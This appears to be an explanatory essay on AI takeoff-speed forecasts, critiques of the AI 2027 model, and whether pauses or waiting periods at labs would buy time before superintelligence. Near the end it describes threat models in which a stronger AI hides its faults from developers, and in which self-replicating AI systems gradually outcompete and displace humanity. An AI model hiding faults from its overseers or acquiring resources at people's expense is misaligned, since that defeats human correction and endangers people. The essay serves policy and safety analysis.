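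Takeoff speed in the new model depends heavily on whether each doubling of the research speed-up takes more or less time than the last. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling take 20 per cent longer than the one before. The main reason for the change is that the project lowered its estimate of how quickly AI acquires research taste. It based the new estimate on how fast AI had crossed the human range on other measures.

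Going from a speed-up of 5 to one of 2,000 takes nearly nine doublings. Suppose the first takes two months. At the old ratio, all nine take just over six months, and the last takes less than four days. At the new ratio, all nine take about three and a half years, and the last takes almost nine months. AI passes through the same levels either way, but at the new ratio people would have time to study the most capable systems before something better replaced them.

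The full model is somewhat faster than this example because it also includes growth in computing power and further automation of coding. In 38 per cent of simulations, research taste alone makes successive doublings faster. After adjusting for factors outside the model, Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 60 per cent chance within three years.

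### How the forecasts have fared

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace the story predicted. In July, a preliminary analysis of further data raised this to about 75 per cent.

AI 2027 predicted that AI would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of the scenario's descriptions of AI products were on schedule, but thought AI was speeding up research less than predicted.

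At 65 per cent of the pace in AI 2027, the takeoff it placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both estimates are based on the assumption that a later takeoff would also be proportionally slower. Kokotajlo doubted this, because a later takeoff might begin with far more computers and be extremely fast.

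Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, has moved his forecasts later and then earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that his median date for human-level AI was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 a month later and the end of 2029 by August. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, his median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding systems had improved faster than he expected.

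The largest revision came in November 2026, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use that assessment to calculate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months earlier than in the story. Less than three months before, the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by then, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. All the forecasters now think that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, which would put it less than a year after SAR if SAR also arrives in 2027.

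The group estimated SAR's arrival in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in researchers' estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI can do | late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
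| Keep only the model runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the methods behind these dates draw on the same recent evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The earliest date comes from model runs that the group, in August, had considered very unlikely. That forecast becomes later when it includes the group's estimate that the AI-driven acceleration was only 1.2-fold in May. Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. He warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the date.

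### Objections to the speed

Some critics disputed the forecast of when takeoff would start. *AI 2027* partly relied on "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. In the forecast, the horizon first doubles in four months, and each later doubling is 15 per cent easier. If "easier" means 15 per cent quicker, infinitely many doublings take about 27 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite by then whether it started at 30 minutes or 30 seconds. The forecasters defend the general shape of the curve because they expect AI eventually to outperform people at coding tasks of any length.

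The blogger titotal published a long critique of the timeline models. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters accept a few mistakes but reject most of the criticisms. Their December model corrected other errors in the old one, including a bug that exaggerated how much early AI systems would speed up research. By August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also called the reliance on time horizons a huge weakness. They turned to two other measures, how much AI helps programmers and how much income it earns.

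Objections to the takeoff itself usually start from bottlenecks. For example, if AI can't speed up a tenth of the work, research can get at most ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could also choose better experiments. Even when half of the work is running experiments that AI can't speed up, research can more than double in speed if each experiment yields far more information. This is a good answer to a fixed tenfold limit, but the forecast then depends on AI's research taste rising far above the human range. Their main evidence for this is that the best researchers seem much better than the median ones, with no sign of a ceiling.

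Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both then at Epoch AI, argued that shortages of computing power and data would stop a software-driven explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that both shortages matter but expect higher returns to research. Davidson's estimate of those returns lies between the two positions and has fallen. In 2022 it implied each doubling would take about 30 per cent less time than the last, but by 2025 only about 11 per cent less, which would make the later stages much longer than those in *AI 2027*.

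### Plateaus or marks on a curve

*AI 2027* calculates takeoff as a smooth curve, although its named agents and milestones make progress look like a series of separate steps. Replacing Agent-2 with Agent-3 raises the research speed-up only from 3x to 4x. The speed-up then rises from 4x to 25x in five months, while the model is still called Agent-3. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, and Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3. If daily updates continued from March to December 2027, there would be about 275 versions between the superhuman coder and superintelligence.

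The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its later model uses the same formulas throughout, but still describes the periods as "natural stages" because the way research works changes at two of the milestones. After the Automated Coder, faster coding matters less and less because research is held up waiting for experiments. After SAR, human researchers no longer contribute. Mowshowitz similarly says that self-improvement has no exact starting moment, but that it is still useful to speak of a time when it has clearly begun.

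This defence works for AC and SAR, which mark changes in who does the research. It works less well for the superintelligent researcher and superintelligence, which are defined as being twice as far above the best people as the best are above the median. Changing the threshold from two times to three would delay both milestones without changing anything that happens.

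## Slowing AI development to lengthen each stage

In *AI 2027*, the three stages between the superhuman coder and superintelligence last nine months in total. Suppose again that a company needs three months to test each system. If one system led for all nine months, the company would have six months after testing to apply what it had learned. If nine systems led for a month each, the company could not finish testing any of them before the next arrived.

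A longer stage would give researchers more time to find a system's faults before building its successor, and to use the system for safety research. Governments would also have more time to respond, but they need much more than researchers do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He points out that AI models could hardly program four years ago and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Extending a stage from one month to two might help engineers a great deal but still leave legislators too little time to act.

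### Newman's forecast of a long intermediate period

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, argues in his GPT-4-era essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* that this period deserves attention. The term refers to the point at which AI begins to modestly exceed people at almost all economically meaningful tasks. No system has yet reached this point, which is close to the definition of TED-AI.

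Newman gives two reasons to focus on the period after that point. People must have ways to manage systems smarter than themselves when it begins. Much of the most important safety work would also happen during it, because researchers could get help from general-purpose AI and practise their methods on systems where the results matter. He also expects "wake-up calls", cases of AI misbehaviour serious enough to make people act but not too serious to recover from.

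Newman expects ability at any one task to rise steeply. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary, and who takes twice as long over each, needs four times as long to finish the project. Small differences in skill multiply, so an AI can go from failing at a task to doing it easily in a single generation. But different tasks become feasible at different times, and Newman doubts that one generation will master all of AI research. Training runs would still take time and expensive hardware, and each further gain in intelligence might be harder. He therefore expects the period to last "years (if not decades)".

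Some of the evidence behind that forecast is out of date. Newman wrote that computers could not yet match a competent human at software engineering, which is now one of their strongest areas. His point about hardware is still supported by the AI Futures Project's model, in which waiting for experiments is a major bottleneck. But Lifland, who helped build that model, thinks there is a real chance that superintelligence will follow the Automated Coder within a year, so companies and governments can't count on having years between the two unless they deliberately slow down.

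### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They argued that society might need the option to slow down, but that no company or country wants to do so alone. In September, Amodei agreed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI's abilities should grow more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

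In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

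The second step is an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's proposed 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six waits would add up to a delay of 84 days only if all capabilities research stopped during each one.

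### Why a six-week delay buys two or three days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The figure is small because Anthropic has not stopped the rest of its research. Its staff can still look for better algorithms, run smaller experiments and use existing models to write code. They lose only six weeks of help from the new model. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model would make research 7 per cent faster than the old one does. Researchers without it for 42 days would fall behind by 7 per cent of that time, or about three days. The January training run can also use any better methods they find in the meantime, which reduces the loss further.

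This estimate measures only how much later dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's security staff still get six weeks to prepare the model's security before the model exists, and that may be far more valuable than a three-day delay.

A waiting period has a larger effect on timing because it applies to every new model. Each model starts helping with research later, so its successor arrives later, and the delays accumulate. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate the effect on when superintelligence arrives using the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so their results are not independent of Lifland's.

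| Measure | What it postpones | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
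| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for each new model | superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Even the 60-day wait adds only about four months, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

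The two measures also affect the size of the steps differently. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) argues against blocking training because better methods would pile up in the meantime and the next model would benefit from all of them at once. A longer stage would therefore end in a larger step. annawang would let training continue but restrict each new version to safety testing for a fixed period.

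### Safety knowledge and time exposed to danger

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, has built a mathematical model of the passage from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. It puts capability, *F*, on a scale from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. Progress depends on how productive research is at the current level and on how much computing power goes into it:

rate of progress = research productivity × √(research computing power)

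Research is ten times as productive at TED-AI as at the Automated Coder, because better AI does better research. Total computing power doubles every six months. A company going at full speed uses half of it for capabilities research, 5 per cent for safety, and the rest to serve customers. The passage then takes 18 months, with about 15 spent on the first half of the scale and only three on the second.

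The danger in any month comes from two sources. "State hazard" is the risk of having AI at a given level in use, and it builds up with time. "Step hazard" is the risk of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × rate of progress) × e^(−*S*)

A year of safety research at the usual rate adds 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later level to 36 per cent of what it would have been. During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues. Slowing development therefore gives people more safety knowledge by the time they reach each new level, but exposes them to the current level's risks for longer.

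Two hypothetical cases show how slowing development can either raise or lower the probability of catastrophe. Hazards add up, and a total hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). The calculation leaves out growth in computing power.

| | Early pause | Late pause |
|---|---|---|
| State hazard when the pause begins | 0.01 a month | 0.10 a month |
| Later hazard without a pause | 1.00 | 0.50 |
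| Hazard during a 12-month pause | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Later hazard after the pause | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Chance of catastrophe without a pause | 63% | 39% |
| Chance of catastrophe with the pause | 35% | 60% |

With Gan's learning rate, a pause reduces total risk if the hazard still to come is more than about 11.6 times the current monthly state hazard. A pause helps most when present systems are fairly safe and much greater dangers lie ahead. If the present system is already very dangerous, people would have to stop using it as well as stop building its successor.

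A company could also learn faster during a pause by moving its research computers to safety work, which would give safety 55 per cent of computing power, eleven times its usual share. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so knowledge would grow only 2.2 times as fast. At that rate, the company would learn as much in one year as it normally would in 26 months.

At full speed, Gan's scenario carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, with three-quarters of the hazard in the last three months. The 75 per cent and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan does not present them as estimates. He set the learning rate so that a one-year pause would reduce the risk to 40 per cent, so the model can show when a pause would work better or worse, but it is not evidence that pausing works.

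### Computing power that grows during a pause

In Gan's model, a company that pauses for a year restarts with four times the computing power, which doubles its research speed. The table applies his equation to four equal stretches of capability, assuming that researchers find no better methods during the pause. Times are in months and rounded.

| Stretch of capability | Full speed | 12-month pause at the Automated Coder | 12-month pause halfway | Research share cut from 50% to 5% throughout |
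|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 11.0 | 18.4 | 11.0 | 23.2 |
| Second quarter | 4.1 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Third quarter | 1.9 | 1.4 | 13.0 | 2.6 |
| Last quarter | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| **Total** | **18.0** | **23.2** | **28.6** | **33.1** |

A pause lengthens the stage in which it happens and shortens every stage after it. The year-long pause at the Automated Coder postpones TED-AI by only about five months, because faster research afterwards makes up the other seven. After a 36-month pause at the same point, getting from the Automated Coder to TED-AI would take 3.6 months. An agreement that also limited new chips and data centres would shorten the later stages less.

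Cutting the computing power used for research to a tenth of its usual level lengthens all four stretches, but the last still takes only 1.3 months. A developer who needs three months to test a system would have to slow down much more near the end, or pause there.

### How long rivals could keep a pause

Growing computing power also makes it easier for one side to break an agreement. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind the leading country and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If only the leader stops, fewer of these ideas are left to spread as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If both countries stop and the follower secretly restarts after a year, its extra computers let it catch up in 8.6 months. If it restarts after two years, it needs only 5.7 months.

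The leader then has less time to discover the cheating and respond, so deterring it requires more intensive monitoring. Both countries will pay for monitoring only as long as it costs less than they gain from the agreement. With Gan's illustrative costs, they stop paying once the follower can catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens almost 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring lets the pause last nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the pause becomes more valuable to them and can last about 25 months.

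These periods are much shorter than some proposed pauses. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would hold AI at the level of top human experts for five years from 2035. That would be longer than any leading model has lasted so far, but the agreement would need much cheaper monitoring than in Gan's main example, or some other way to offset the growth in computing power.

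In Gan's main results, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 per cent when both countries race, 27 per cent with a 12-month joint pause and 7 per cent with a 24-month one. Nearly all of this benefit depends on the assumption that the first country to reach TED-AI ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI for defence. If the other country instead carries on to TED-AI by itself, the risk is still 79 per cent with a 24-month pause.

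Slowing down unilaterally can increase global risk. One rule in the model requires researchers to use an AI from a fixed number of months earlier, like a longer version of Anthropic's waiting period. The rule lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 68 per cent. But if a foreign rival keeps racing, the rule raises the global risk from 80 to 87 per cent, because the leader slows down most near the end, when both countries' systems are dangerous, and the rival can catch up.

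In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland, by contrast, would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious about negotiating. He considers an international agreement necessary because he thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing the race.

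### Whether lessons carry over to stronger systems

Longer stages help much less if lessons from one system do not apply to the next. A near-human AI may misbehave clumsily enough for its developers to notice and correct it. A much stronger AI might hide the same fault, or have faults that only appear with abilities the earlier system lacked. annawang expects more capable models to show problems that short tests are less likely to reveal, such as those that arise when many copies work together or when a model works for a long time and remembers what it has done.

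Gan's model assumes that all safety knowledge carries over to later systems, which is probably too optimistic. In the early-pause example above, a year's pause reduced the chance of catastrophe from 63 to 35 per cent. If only half of the knowledge gained during the pause carried over, the chance would be 49 per cent. If none did, it would rise to 66 per cent, because people would have spent another year exposed to the current system without making later ones safer.

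One reply is to give stronger models longer tests. annawang suggests starting with a minimum of ten days and possibly raising it to 90. Another is to keep the steps between models small, since lessons from one model are more likely to hold for a slightly better system than for a vastly better one. If a company kept training new models on the same schedule but put less computing power into capabilities research, each model would improve less on the last. A long halt followed by rapid progress would make the steps larger.

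Newman's hope that AI will help with safety research is also a partial answer. A near-human system could help people study its successor even if the two had different faults. But researchers would have to trust its work, and Lifland doubts that this help would make superintelligence safe within a year or two. The case for longer stages is therefore stronger for problems that people can find and fix repeatedly, such as poor security, than for problems that first appear in a system too capable to correct.

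### A gradual passage that ends badly

A slow takeoff could also end in disaster for people even if every stage goes well. Suppose the first advanced AI systems treat people well and leave Earth to them. Those systems build others, and the ones that acquire the most resources and make the most copies of themselves become the most common. After many generations, few may care about people. People could not compete with them for land or energy, and might die out within decades even though no system made a large jump in intelligence or seized power.

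On this view, the length of each stage matters less than whether anyone sets lasting limits on such competition. AI systems that still cared about people might foresee the problem and agree on limits, but they would have to act while they were still the most powerful systems. If they thought and reproduced thousands of times faster than people, even a year might be too long to wait. A longer early stage would help if people and AI used it to agree on limits before the competition began.

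An opposing argument is that nobody can plan very far ahead. Someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 might have foreseen steamships and trains, but not nuclear weapons or the internet, and a plan to control everything that followed would probably have done harm. People might do better to deal with the problems they can already see, which is easier when each stage lasts longer. Even someone who expects AI to eventually kill or overpower humanity has a reason to prefer a slower takeoff, because it would give people more years alive and in charge.
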